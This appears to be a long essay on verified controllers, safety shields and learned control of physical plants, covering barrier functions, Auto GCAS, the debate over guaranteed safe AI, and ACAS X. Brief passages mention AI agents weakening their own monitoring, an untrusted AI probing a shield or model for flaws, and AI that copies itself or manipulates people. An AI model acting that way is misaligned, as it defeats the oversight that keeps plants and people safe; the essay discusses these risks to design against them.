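A shield that picks from a list of actions suits a valve better than a steering wheel. For continuous commands, engineers often use a *safety filter*, which changes the proposed command as little as possible. Suppose the plant obeys x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. The filter needs a *control barrier function* B, which is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. In each cycle it solves a small optimization problem:

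choose u to minimize |u − u_AI|², subject to ∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αB(x)

The left side of the constraint is the rate at which B changes. The constraint lets B fall quickly when the plant is far from the boundary, more slowly as the plant gets closer, and not at all at the boundary. The positive number α sets how late and how sharply the filter intervenes.

For the vehicle, B = s − v²/(2b) turns the constraint into a limit on the acceleration:

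a ≤ b(αB/v − 1)

Take α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s. With 60 m to go, the limit is 2 m/s², so the AI may still accelerate fully. At 43.3 m it must brake at 3 m/s² or harder, and at 33.3 m it must brake fully. The filter brakes earlier but more gently than a switch to full braking at the last safe moment. (The formula assumes continuous correction, so a controller that acts every T seconds needs an extra margin.)

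While B is at least zero, full braking satisfies this constraint, so the filter always has a solution. Other plants don't have this guarantee. Mehmood and colleagues warn that the optimization problem may become unsolvable during operation, which would leave the filter without a safe command. Finding B is also difficult. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes the search as NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

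### Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance

The US Air Force has used a protective system of this kind since 2014, although it guards against the errors of a human pilot rather than an AI. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, become disoriented, or concentrate too long on a target. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

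The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. When a collision is imminent, the system takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The pilot doesn't have to do anything but can override the system, Defence Blog reports.

Pilots also fly low on purpose, so a cautious system would constantly interfere. The requirements that Air Combat Command describes therefore forbid nuisance activations, which means the system may intervene only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Like the Simplex rule, this requirement leaves the main controller in charge as long as recovery is still possible.

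Popular Science describes two cases over Nevada in which the pilot lost consciousness. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

Published counts of saves differ because the total has grown. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The highest count, in EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'*, is 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flight into terrain, which would be nearly three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths if Weber is right about the share caused by such crashes. The F-35 got the system in 2019, and Weber expects it to eventually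 protect more than 3,200 F-35s.

This is good evidence that a simple component can rescue a plant from a capable but fallible controller, but weaker evidence for verified shields. A count of saves doesn't give a failure rate, and the squadron that cleared the system for the F-16 did so by flight testing, according to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. The task is also unusually favourable, because the ground does not move and a fast jet can usually climb away from it.

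### What a shield still needs

A shield depends on a world model just as a verified controller does. Könighofer and colleagues say that it cannot prevent a harm if the model leaves out something relevant to safety. Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, measured the effect of a wrong model. They added a proof-based safety controller to a 2016 version of the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X and simulated encounters chosen because ACAS X handled them badly. When the sensors behaved as the proof assumed, the safety controller prevented every near-collision. With sensor noise that the proof did not cover, the guarantee no longer held, but near-collisions still fell from about 90% of encounters to about 45%.

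The guard also needs reliable information about its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, its sensors classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, so the car never predicted her path. A guard relying on the same perception system would have had the same faulty information. A guard that keeps a drone within a given airspace needs only conventional navigation. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest choosing tasks for which the guard can get reliable information, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track. A verified controller on a public road would also need reliable perception, so this requirement is no reason to prefer one to a guarded AI.

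Proponents reply that a shield's model can be smaller. Könighofer and colleagues leave out whatever does not affect safety, such as a drone's destination. Existing methods can handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more. A delivered controller whose proof covers only safety can use the same reduced model, so a shield saves work mainly because nobody has to analyse the AI itself. A larger or retrained AI can work behind the same shield without a new proof, as long as it controls the same plant through the same actions.

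A shield also needs a safe way out of every state it permits. For a car, this is usually stopping, but operators cannot simply switch off a power grid. Even where shutdown is possible, it may be costly. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear plants therefore place a limiting system between normal control and emergency shutdown, so that shutdown is seldom necessary. If no safe action exists, nobody can compute a shield without relaxing the specification. But a shield requires no more here than a verified controller does, because no controller can guarantee safety in a state from which the environment can force an accident. Simplex with a fixed backup is stricter, because that backup must be able to recover, whereas black-box Simplex accepts any plan that passes the check.

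A shield also does not guarantee useful work. A decision module that rejected every new plan would satisfy Mehmood and colleagues' definition of correctness. They prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, provided that the backup planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists and the module accepts every safe plan. Frequent interventions can also reduce performance. The reply is that operators can judge performance from experience, because a poor choice within the safe region wastes energy or time but causes none of the harms the specification rules out. That reply works for a water heater, but in a power grid, failing to supply a hospital is itself dangerous, so the specification has to include some of the useful work.

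A live AI could also interfere with its shield while the system is running, a risk that a controller delivered in advance avoids. Sha requires that faults in the complex component can neither corrupt the protective one nor delay it. An F-16 pilot may override Auto GCAS, but an untrusted AI must not be able to override its shield. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring show why the system's design, not instructions, has to enforce this separation. Even if the shield is perfectly isolated, the AI can still cause any harm that the specification omits, and it has a new opportunity to do so in every cycle.

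Whether a live AI is worth this risk depends on how much choice the shield leaves it. Near the obstacle, the shield and a delivered controller would both apply the brakes. In the water tank, almost any level between 4 and 93 litres is safe, and the best one depends on a heater whose behaviour the designers do not know. A live AI can keep learning there, but a delivered controller would need someone to find the best level first.

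## The case that proofs about physical systems promise too much

The guarantees for a shield and a delivered controller both depend on a world model, and sceptics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that the model can be good enough to support them. Dickson made this case in an essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and Hatfield-Dodds made it in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), although he likes formal verification and maintains a software-testing tool that about a million developers use. Ammann answered both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Much of the debate concerned DNA synthesis and chatbots, so not every argument applies to a cooling plant.

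### A theorem about a model

Dickson mainly argues that proofs apply to symbols and rules, while a plant is physical. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the lander's software fail. They proved nothing about the landing, or about what a short circuit might do to the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. About half of all missions have failed, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

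The engineers set out to verify only a program, whereas the proof about the vehicle and the obstacle also covers the vehicle's motion. Adding physics makes the model larger, but the model always leaves something out. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a hypothetical proof, based on a computer's circuit diagram and the theory of transistors, that no program can change a certain memory cell. In the discussion below Dickson's essay, Omohundro himself describes an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program flips bits in a memory cell by repeatedly accessing its neighbours. The proof would be valid, but the circuit diagram leaves out how neighbouring cells disturb each other.

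This argument counts against every physical guarantee. Let p be the proven limit on the probability of harm while the model holds, and q the probability that the plant departs from the model. Then

P(harm) ≤ p + q

Better proofs reduce p, but q depends on engineering knowledge. If q is one in a thousand, reducing p from one in a million to zero barely lowers the overall risk. Ammann accepts that her guarantees concern a model, but replies that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that hers at least puts them in writing for others to audit. That is an advantage, though engineers could write down their assumptions without proving anything.

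Dickson also accuses proponents of promising a failure rate of zero. The charge fits Tegmark and Omohundro better than Dalrymple and colleagues, whose specifications may contain probabilities, as Martinez Suñe pointed out in the discussion. Ammann added that one can prove a limit on a probability, for instance that a subsystem has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15 °C. Dickson answered that such limits help little against the gravest threats, since a 1% chance of synthesising a dangerous pathogen is far too high. He also thought a guarantee with 50% confidence would take about as much modelling as one close to 100%.

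His point about modelling matters more for control than his point about pathogens, since regulators already accept small failure rates for airliners. Proving that storms have at most a 1% chance of blacking out a grid requires a reliable upper bound on how often severe storms occur, and records are sparsest for the most severe ones.

### Sound models that are not exact

Ammann's main reply is that a model can be inexact and still support a guarantee. A model is *sound* if everything that follows from it is true of the plant, and *complete* if everything true of the plant follows from it. A safety proof needs only soundness. If the model implies that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, the proof can use that limit even if the model doesn't predict the exact temperature.

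Suppose a server room must never exceed 27 °C. Once a minute, the controller reads the temperature. If it is at least a threshold θ, the controller runs the cooling at full power for the next minute. Otherwise it turns the cooling off. Engineers know only that the room warms by 0.2 to 0.5 °C per minute without cooling, depending on the computers' workload, and that full cooling always lowers the temperature. After a reading just below θ, the room can therefore reach at most θ + 0.5 before the cooling starts. With θ at 26 °C, a room that starts below 26 °C never exceeds 26.5 °C. The proof covers every heating rate in the range, even if the rate changes from minute to minute.

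A wider range is still sound but makes the controller more cautious. If the engineers know only that the room warms by at most 2 °C per minute, they must lower θ to 25 °C and pay for more cooling. If they also can't rule out that the room warms by 0.1 °C per minute at full cooling, no θ works, because the temperature in the model can rise forever. The real room may be safe even though the model is too loose to prove it.

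A range that is too narrow is more dangerous. If the engineers assume a maximum of 0.5 °C per minute and the true maximum is 1.2 °C, the proof with θ at 26 °C remains valid, but the room can reach 27.2 °C.

Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. Dickson argued that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann replies that one could instead check whether a virus has any protein that can help it enter a human cell, and reject any virus that might have one. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she admits it is beyond current capabilities.

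In a comment on her reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound models tight enough to be useful are feasible. That goes too far for small mechanical plants. The model of Mitsch and colleagues lets their ground robot drive through corridors and doorways, under limits on braking and reaction time that engineers can measure. But nobody in this exchange produced such a model for a whole power grid.

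Ammann's own example of an adequate abstraction is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model. The developers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But Ammann notes that the approximation has no certified error bound. A proof would need one, such as a maximum error in the ball's direction for every speed and spin. The robot is evidence that a simple model can support good performance, but not that anyone can show such a model to be sound.

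She suggests that a runtime monitor could detect when the ball stops moving as the model predicts and switch to a backup controller. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. This objection applies only to an unconditional guarantee. If a proof holds as long as the room warms by at most 0.5 °C per minute, the operator has a good reason to measure how fast the room warms.

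### Measuring the starting state

Dickson argues that even with a perfect model, a proof would need detailed data about the world's initial state. He cites a project at Google that mapped about one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. If a system's safety depends on what happens in human brains and bodies, nobody will have the necessary data soon.

Ammann replies that only exact predictions need complete data. Omohundro's example of a weight on a spring shows why. The weight's total energy, ½mv² + ½kx², stays constant, where m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the displacement. Someone who knows only that the starting energy is at most E can't predict where the weight will be at any given moment, but can prove that its displacement will never exceed √(2E/k). The invariants and barrier certificates in the earlier proofs work the same way,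 because they cover a whole set of starting states.

In a chaotic system whose measurement errors double every second, an uncertainty of 1 cm grows to about 10 m in ten seconds. But a controller that measures the state ten times a second starts each cycle with a fresh reading, and the uncertainty grows only to 1.07 cm before the next one. Feedback therefore removes most of the objection about growing errors for systems with good sensors. It doesn't help when no sensor can measure the missing information, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road.

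### Where the difficulty goes

Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Formal methods have trouble with the gap between each level and the next. He says that people who build a world model and a verifier haven't solved the safety problem but have "just moved it around a bit", because they must still convince him that the model matches the world. In the server room, the proof takes two lines, but establishing that the room never warms by more than 0.5 °C per minute could take months of measurement.

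He would rather put the effort into threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. For the server room, this would soon raise the possibility of a blocked duct or a sensor stuck at 22 °C, neither of which appears in the model above. Someone has to ask these questions before a proof is worth having, but a proof can then cover combinations of conditions that nobody could examine one at a time.

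Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model has far too many parameters to verify. Ammann largely agrees, but the objection matters less here because her proposal doesn't require anyone to verify the AI that writes the controller.

Engineers can also combine proof with testing. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, a participant with knowledge of chip design said that engineers in that field prove small parts correct and test the complete design with randomised simulations. Proving even a single circuit for double-precision division took 7.5 hours of computation. Combining the two methods is sensible for controllers too, since the controller is often small while the plant is large.

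In the discussion, Omohundro argued that engineers already build durable bridges by following design rules, and that an AI could prove its designs follow those rules. Another participant replied that the rules work because the engineers using them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that satisfies every rule and still falls down. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries.

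This is a serious problem for anyone who lets an untrusted AI write controllers. A human engineer who unknowingly relies on a false assumption may never meet the case where it matters, but an AI that searches for flaws will steer towards that case. Even an honest AI may reach it by optimising performance in a model that is too optimistic in some respect. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one, which leaves the AI no choice except whether to answer. But few control tasks have a single correct solution. In the server room, for example, any θ up to 26.5 °C is safe. Ammann would also accept a limit on how much information the AI's choice can carry, which suits control better.

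Dickson also doubted that AI would help in time. He granted that AI would probably get better at finding proofs, but he expected only superintelligence to provide major help with the whole task, which would be too late. He argued that experts had already spent millions of hours on the underlying models, and that even many AI systems as capable as human experts might not be enough to finish them.

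Dickson wrote this in 2024. According to Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, the success rate of AI at verifying programs then rose from 68% to 96% in a year. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model, and about 45% of them came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Doubts about how soon AI could find difficult proofs are now out of date, but Dickson's doubts about modelling still hold, because no theorem prover can work out how fast a particular room heats up. Ammann expects AI to help with modelling too, by drafting parts of models and finding surprising consequences for people to check. That would speed up writing the models, but the measurements would still have to come from the plant.

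### Open worlds

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, wrote in a comment on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* that "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". A car may encounter toddlers, kangaroos or a kind of scooter invented after its makers wrote the model. To prove the car safe, they would have to quantify their ignorance perfectly, which he considers impossible. The reply accepted this as a general claim, but not for the narrower task of designing cars that don't cause accidents.

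A sound model can include the kangaroo without naming it, by allowing for any object that approaches from any direction at up to 10 m/s. In the braking example, a vehicle at 20 m/s needs up to 3.47 s to react and stop. The object can cover 34.7 m in that time, so the vehicle must keep about 71 m clear. With people 2 m away, it could travel at only 0.36 m/s, about a quarter of walking pace. For it to go faster, its makers must assume something about how people behave, which is the kind of assumption Dietterich distrusts.

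Statistical guarantees do not avoid this problem. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018) guarantees that a detector will flag most objects of kinds it has never seen. The guarantee assumes that the new objects come from a fixed probability distribution, and it needs more data the rarer they are. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), Dietterich instead treats safety as continual redesign, in which engineers watch for anomalies and near misses and adapt the system.

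Ammann answers that designers can list the states the plant must avoid and those it should reach, instead of defining everything people mean by safety. Verification then becomes a *reach-avoid* problem. For example, the server room might have to cool to 24 °C within an hour without ever exceeding 27 °C. Omohundro similarly defended the proposal for DNA synthesis machines, saying that the machine would only have to check whether a sequence is on an approved list, not judge whether it is harmful.

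Such specifications suit some domains much better than others. Ammann recommends her approach for fields that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as power grids and supply chains. She excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what particular people do.

Hatfield-Dodds took up this restriction in his comment on her reply (*All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*). He complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but to the dangers of current or near-future AI in general when arguing that guarantees are important. He conceded that these are often different advocates. But Ammann makes both arguments in the same essay. She offers the approach as a way to contain AI that might manipulate people or copy itself to other computers, and another commenter asked her what a sound over-approximation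 of human psychology would look like. Her essay also argues, though, that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, and that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI could do.

The complaint is a fair criticism of the larger programme, but it barely weakens the case for verified controllers. A safer grid controller is worth having even if it does nothing to contain a chatbot. The grid isn't fully closed either, since its load depends on millions of people. Ammann relies on the law of large numbers to average out their individual choices. If a million similar households use electricity independently, their total demand varies, relative to its size, only a thousandth as much as a single household's. In a heatwave they all turn on their air conditioning together, so the model needs a separate limit for that.

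## The case for direct learned control, and what verification costs

Even when they have a sound model of a plant, engineers may prefer an unverified learned controller because it performs better or adapts sooner. Experiments on real machines give good evidence that learned controllers can beat hand-designed ones, but much less evidence that the AI has to keep learning, or stay in the loop at all, for them to do so.

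### Tools and agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the general case for AI that acts. It responds to a proposal to keep AI safe by confining it to being a tool. A *tool AI* works out the best action and reports it to people, who decide whether to carry it out, whereas an *agent AI* carries out the action itself.

Branwen makes an economic argument that competitors will be tempted to remove human checks because people are slow. If a human check takes half the time of each decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the rate of decisions. As the AI improves, a larger share of the remaining delay and error comes from the person checking it.

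The other argument is that an agent can learn more because it chooses its own experiments, while a tool learns only from the data it is given. A collection of random robot-arm movements contains hardly any successful grips, so a tool learns little from it. A robot that tries its best guess, sees what happens and tries again makes steady progress. Data from human experts doesn't show what follows from the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them. Branwen adds that an agent can always restrict itself to giving advice, so given enough data to learn when acting helps, it should never do worse than a tool.

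A delivered controller acts without anyone's approval, so it isn't a tool in this sense. The braking rule, for example, acts ten times a second. The argument about speed may even favour such a controller, since a short program can run on hardware far too small for the AI that wrote it. The AI can also act as an agent while it designs the controller, running repeated trials in a simulator or experimenting on the plant before the handover.

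The delivered controller does not learn from events after the handover. A live AI could run the same controller and depart from it only when it thought it had found something better. Its advantage is therefore the benefit of what it learns, minus the harm from mistaken departures. That advantage may be very small in a plant that hardly changes.

### Cooling plants

The best evidence for letting a learned controller act directly comes from air conditioning. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested an AI from DeepMind and Google on two cooling plants, one serving a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the AI read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as the target temperature of the chilled water. It sampled about 100,000 permitted combinations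 and used a group of neural networks to predict the energy use and side effects of each. It discarded those likely to break a limit, then usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use, but occasionally tried another to learn more. The plant's ordinary controllers then worked to meet the chosen targets.

The AI and the existing rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers ignored the first two hours after every switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI reduced energy use by 9% on the campus and 13% in the other building, compared with the rule-based controller. Engineers had tuned the rules shortly before the trial, so the savings might be larger at an average plant.

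This AI retrained its networks every day on all the data collected so far. Records from the rule-based controller had been poor training data. The controller had nearly always used the same settings, so the networks often learned to ignore the settings. The AI's more varied choices produced better data, as Branwen's argument predicts. Retraining also helps with *drift*, a change in the plant that makes a model of it less accurate. For example, dirt and mineral deposits gradually reduce a chiller's efficiency until someone cleans it, and temperature sensors slowly lose their calibration.

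The trial doesn't show how much of the saving came from continued learning. The savings grew over time, but Luo and colleagues suggest this could be due to more data, software fixes, or autumn weather that left more room for optimisation. They had no time to test other versions of the AI alongside it, so nobody knows how a copy that had stopped learning would have performed.

They chose reinforcement learning partly to avoid creating and maintaining a detailed physical model of each building, which a proof would require. Even without a proof, they needed 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the measurements. The facility managers had never had to state their requirements so exactly, and some combinations of limits ruled out every possible action. Anyone writing a formal specification for such a plant would face the same problems.

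Later work has not established how well the savings last. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still bases its case for learned control of commercial cooling on these two trials, and says they do not amount to a broad, durable rollout. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) reports up to 28% less power use than rule-based control for a plant that cools nine buildings at an Australian university. But *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) warns that simplified assumptions about load inflate simulated results, and that learned controllers have performed worse in the field when conditions changed.

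### Fusion plasmas

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a hot plasma inside a ring-shaped vessel. If the plasma is elongated, it drifts up or down unless the magnetic coils constantly correct its position. Engineers usually build several nested controllers for this and must do a lot of new design work whenever they want a different plasma shape.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced these controllers with one neural network that commands all 19 control coils of the Swiss tokamak TCV. They trained it in a simulator, varying the plasma's properties and including the delays and noise of the real equipment. A much larger network evaluated the controller's actions during training but did not run on the tokamak. They compiled the small network into a program that issues commands 10,000 times a second with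 fixed weights.

In a test that took the plasma through a series of positions and shapes, the typical error was 0.62 kA in the plasma current and 0.75 cm in the position of the boundary. The researchers had considered 5 kA and 2 cm reasonable targets. The same method kept two plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably have done this, but only with a lot of work, so the gain they claim is largely a reduction in design effort.

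Learned controllers have since run the magnetic fields of four other tokamaks, according to *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev et al., 2026). *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma et al., 2026) compared a frozen learned controller with the conventional one on one of these machines, in China. In each of seven discharges, the conventional controller held the plasma's vertical position for 100 milliseconds, then the learned one took over for the next 100. The average error was typically between 1 and 5 mm for both, but the learned controller used less coil voltage in all seven.

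A classical correction also improved the learned controller. In one simulated test, the learned controller accumulated about twice as much time-weighted error as the conventional controller. When Xing and colleagues added an integral term, which builds up a correction for as long as an error persists, the learned controller's error fell to less than half the conventional controller's.

The frozen controller did worse when the plant changed. In one discharge it kept running while the plasma current ramped down, and the plasma began to drift and oscillate more strongly. A controller that learns during operation should have an advantage here, although the episode lasted a tenth of a second, which leaves little time to learn. Xing and colleagues suggest either a more robust design or a controller that re-estimates the plant's properties.

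### Racing drones

A drone racing controller has to fly fast without crashing. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compares reinforcement learning with two forms of *optimal control*, which computes commands from a mathematical model of the drone. Trajectory tracking plans the fastest possible flight in advance and corrects deviations from it. Contouring control follows a path but chooses its speed during the flight. Both forms solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle, whereas the learned controller is a fixed network trained in simulation. The table gives average lap times and the share of successful attempts.

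| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model used for design | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| More realistic simulation | no success | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no success | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

On the simple model, the learned controller was the slowest and the most reliable. It became the fastest only when the drone behaved differently from the model. The fastest possible trajectory uses all the available thrust, which leaves none to correct an error.

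Song and colleagues found that reinforcement learning's advantage came from a better objective, not better optimisation. When both methods had to follow the same trajectory, optimal control followed it more closely. But reinforcement learning was rewarded for progress towards the next gate instead of for staying near a planned path, so it could adjust its route and keep further from the edges of the gates.

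A model-based controller can also use that objective. In *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, Zhao, Guan and Li (2025) gave it to a controller that tests many command sequences on its model in each cycle. The controller matched or beat versions that follow a planned path.

Learned controllers have also continued to improve. Song's drone relied on an external motion-capture system for its position. In April 2025 a drone with a single camera and its own motion sensors beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi, as Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report in *MonoRace*. Its controller, a network with three layers of 64 neurons trained in simulation, sent commands to the motors 500 times a second. *Race to Recovery* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning is the strongest demonstrated approach to racing and drifting, ahead of human experts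 and optimal control.

None of these racing networks learned during a flight. In Song's experiment, a network trained entirely in advance beat two methods that recomputed their plans in every cycle. The racing and tokamak results therefore support learning before deployment, not a live AI. Their controllers differ from a delivered verified controller only in lacking a proof, but outside racing that is a large difference, because Song's controller failed in 15% of its real-world attempts.

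### Four ways in which verification costs performance

*Caution about the worst case* is the easiest drawback to calculate. In the example of the vehicle and the obstacle, brakes that deliver 6 m/s² require a gap of about 36 m at 20 m/s. If the engineers can rely on only 3 m/s² because the road may be wet, the gap rises to about 70 m. With 36 m of clear road, the vehicle may then accelerate only below 14.2 m/s (51 km/h) instead of 20 m/s (72 km/h), even on a dry road, where the extra caution has no benefit.

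Unverified controllers need safety margins too. Other researchers had made trajectory tracking work on a real drone by planning with less thrust than the drone could deliver. Every flight succeeded, but a lap took 6.12 s, 14% longer than with Song's learned controller. Bahnam and colleagues found the same trade-off between speed and reliability among their networks. The most reliable one completed 88% of its 43 flights, but its best time was roughly 40% longer than the fastest network's.

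A proof of safety requires additional caution because it must cover every case in the model, including those that almost never occur and so get little weight in training. Better measurement can recover some of the loss. For example, a vehicle that measures road grip could use 6 m/s² on dry roads and 3 m/s² on wet ones. The proof would then depend on the sensor never overestimating the grip.

A designer may also have to *restrict the controller to a form that a verifier can handle*. Verifiers often enclose all the states a plant could reach in a simple shape, such as an interval. Suppose a state x lies between −1 and 1, and the controller subtracts half of x at each step. The true range halves each time. A crude verifier that treats the state and the correction as independent adds ±0.5 to ±1 and gets ±1.5. After ten steps, the true range is about ±0.001, but the computed range is about ±58,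 which is too wide to be useful.

Good verifiers keep track of such dependencies, but larger networks make this harder. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) shows that the bounds on a system's future states become looser as the network grows, which gives designers a reason to keep networks small. For fast plants, this restriction may cost little, because the hardware already demands a small network. The drone that beat the world champions needed only 192 neurons in its hidden layers. (A proof about that drone would also need sound models of its aerodynamics and its camera, which would be much harder to obtain.)

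Designers can also train a large network freely and correct it afterwards, or train the controller and its certificate together. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) repairs a trained controller and measures how much larger the repair makes it. The larger controller needs more hardware but does not necessarily perform worse.

Verification can also shrink the operating region, because a certificate may cover only some of the states from which the controller would succeed. In the *LLM2Cert* example at the beginning, the barrier is a circle of radius 1 around the origin, but the nearest forbidden point is 1.83 away. The plant may be safe if it starts between the two, but the certificate doesn't cover it there. An operator who wants the guarantee must keep the plant inside the circle or find a better certificate.

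Unverified controllers also have limits, which engineers have to find by testing. Adishchev and colleagues tried a learned controller on 1,024 different targets for a simulated start-up of the tokamak EAST. The controller brought the plasma into the desired type of configuration in 86% of cases and held it there to the end in 58%. For the highest third of target currents, it held the configuration to the end in only 28%. The researchers believe that many of the failed targets were physically out of reach. Restricting a controller to its proven region therefore loses only the cases outside that region where it would have worked.

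Finally, a shield reduces performance whenever it replaces a harmless action. If a shield for the vehicle assumes braking of 3 m/s², it blocks every attempt to accelerate when the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s with between 36 and 70 m to go, even on a dry road where the brakes deliver 6 m/s². A model that matches the actual braking more closely reduces these unnecessary interventions. Intervention does not always reduce performance, though. The shields of Mehmood and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues caused no extra failures in simulated navigation.

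### Certified and uncertified controllers on the same task

Direct comparisons are scarce and mostly involve small simulated problems. In these, certified controllers have done well.

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) compares controllers that use images to keep a vehicle in its lane. The reward at each step is 1 on the centre line and falls to 0 at the edge of the permitted zone. Over 200 steps from 100 random starting states, the controller trained for verification earned about as much reward as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three settings tested. It also had a significantly higher guaranteed probability of staying in its lane than any of the baselines.

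But the guarantee is weaker than the proof about braking. The researchers drew 2,000 starting states at random and used a verifier to check whether the vehicle, starting from each one, stays in its lane for a fixed number of steps. They used statistics to extend the result to the whole starting region. If all 2,000 passed, for example, one could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 99.85% of starting states are safe for that number of steps. The remaining 0.15% could still contain a dangerous group of states, and the result doesn't cover later steps.

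The certified controller had a much clearer advantage in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, where a simulated vehicle follows a path proposed by a neural network. The controller was provably safe from every permitted starting state. The paper compared it with a safety filter whose control barrier function was a trained network. Only 46.4% of 1,000 runs with this filter were safe, because training had enforced the barrier conditions only at sampled states. An unsound filter is a weak baseline, and the result concerns safety, not speed or energy, but it shows that a component can have the drawbacks of a shield without guaranteeing safety.

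Neither result meets Dalrymple's aim for ARIA's programme, which was to beat uncertified controllers on both performance and resilience in a complex, important system. ARIA dropped that test before anyone ran it, and there is no sign that anyone else has passed it. The lane-keeping controller only equalled the reward of the controllers it was compared with, and the task was simple. ACAS X, which uses a policy computed in advance, is a far more important system and improves on its predecessor, but its proofs cover only part of its advice.

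The cooling plants would be a suitable place to try a certified controller. Their operators already know what a learning AI can save and have written down the limits it must operate within. The certified controller could alternate with the AI day by day, as the rule-based controller did. Someone would first have to build the physical model that Luo and colleagues chose to do without.

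## ACAS X as a test of a policy computed in advance

ACAS X, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, is the fullest precedent for computing a controller before deployment. Its developers replaced hand-written logic with a table that a computer optimised on the ground, and a separate group then tried to prove that the table's advice is safe.

### Why engineers wanted to replace TCAS

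The older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), grew out of a series of mid-air collisions. One over the Grand Canyon in 1956 killed 128 people. Two more, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, killed 226 in total and led the US Congress to require a collision avoidance system on board. Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must now carry one.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how TCAS chooses a maneuver. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and estimates how soon the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will then be. If both are small, it simulates a climb and a descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to respond and then accelerates at a quarter of gravity. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest rate that gives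 enough.

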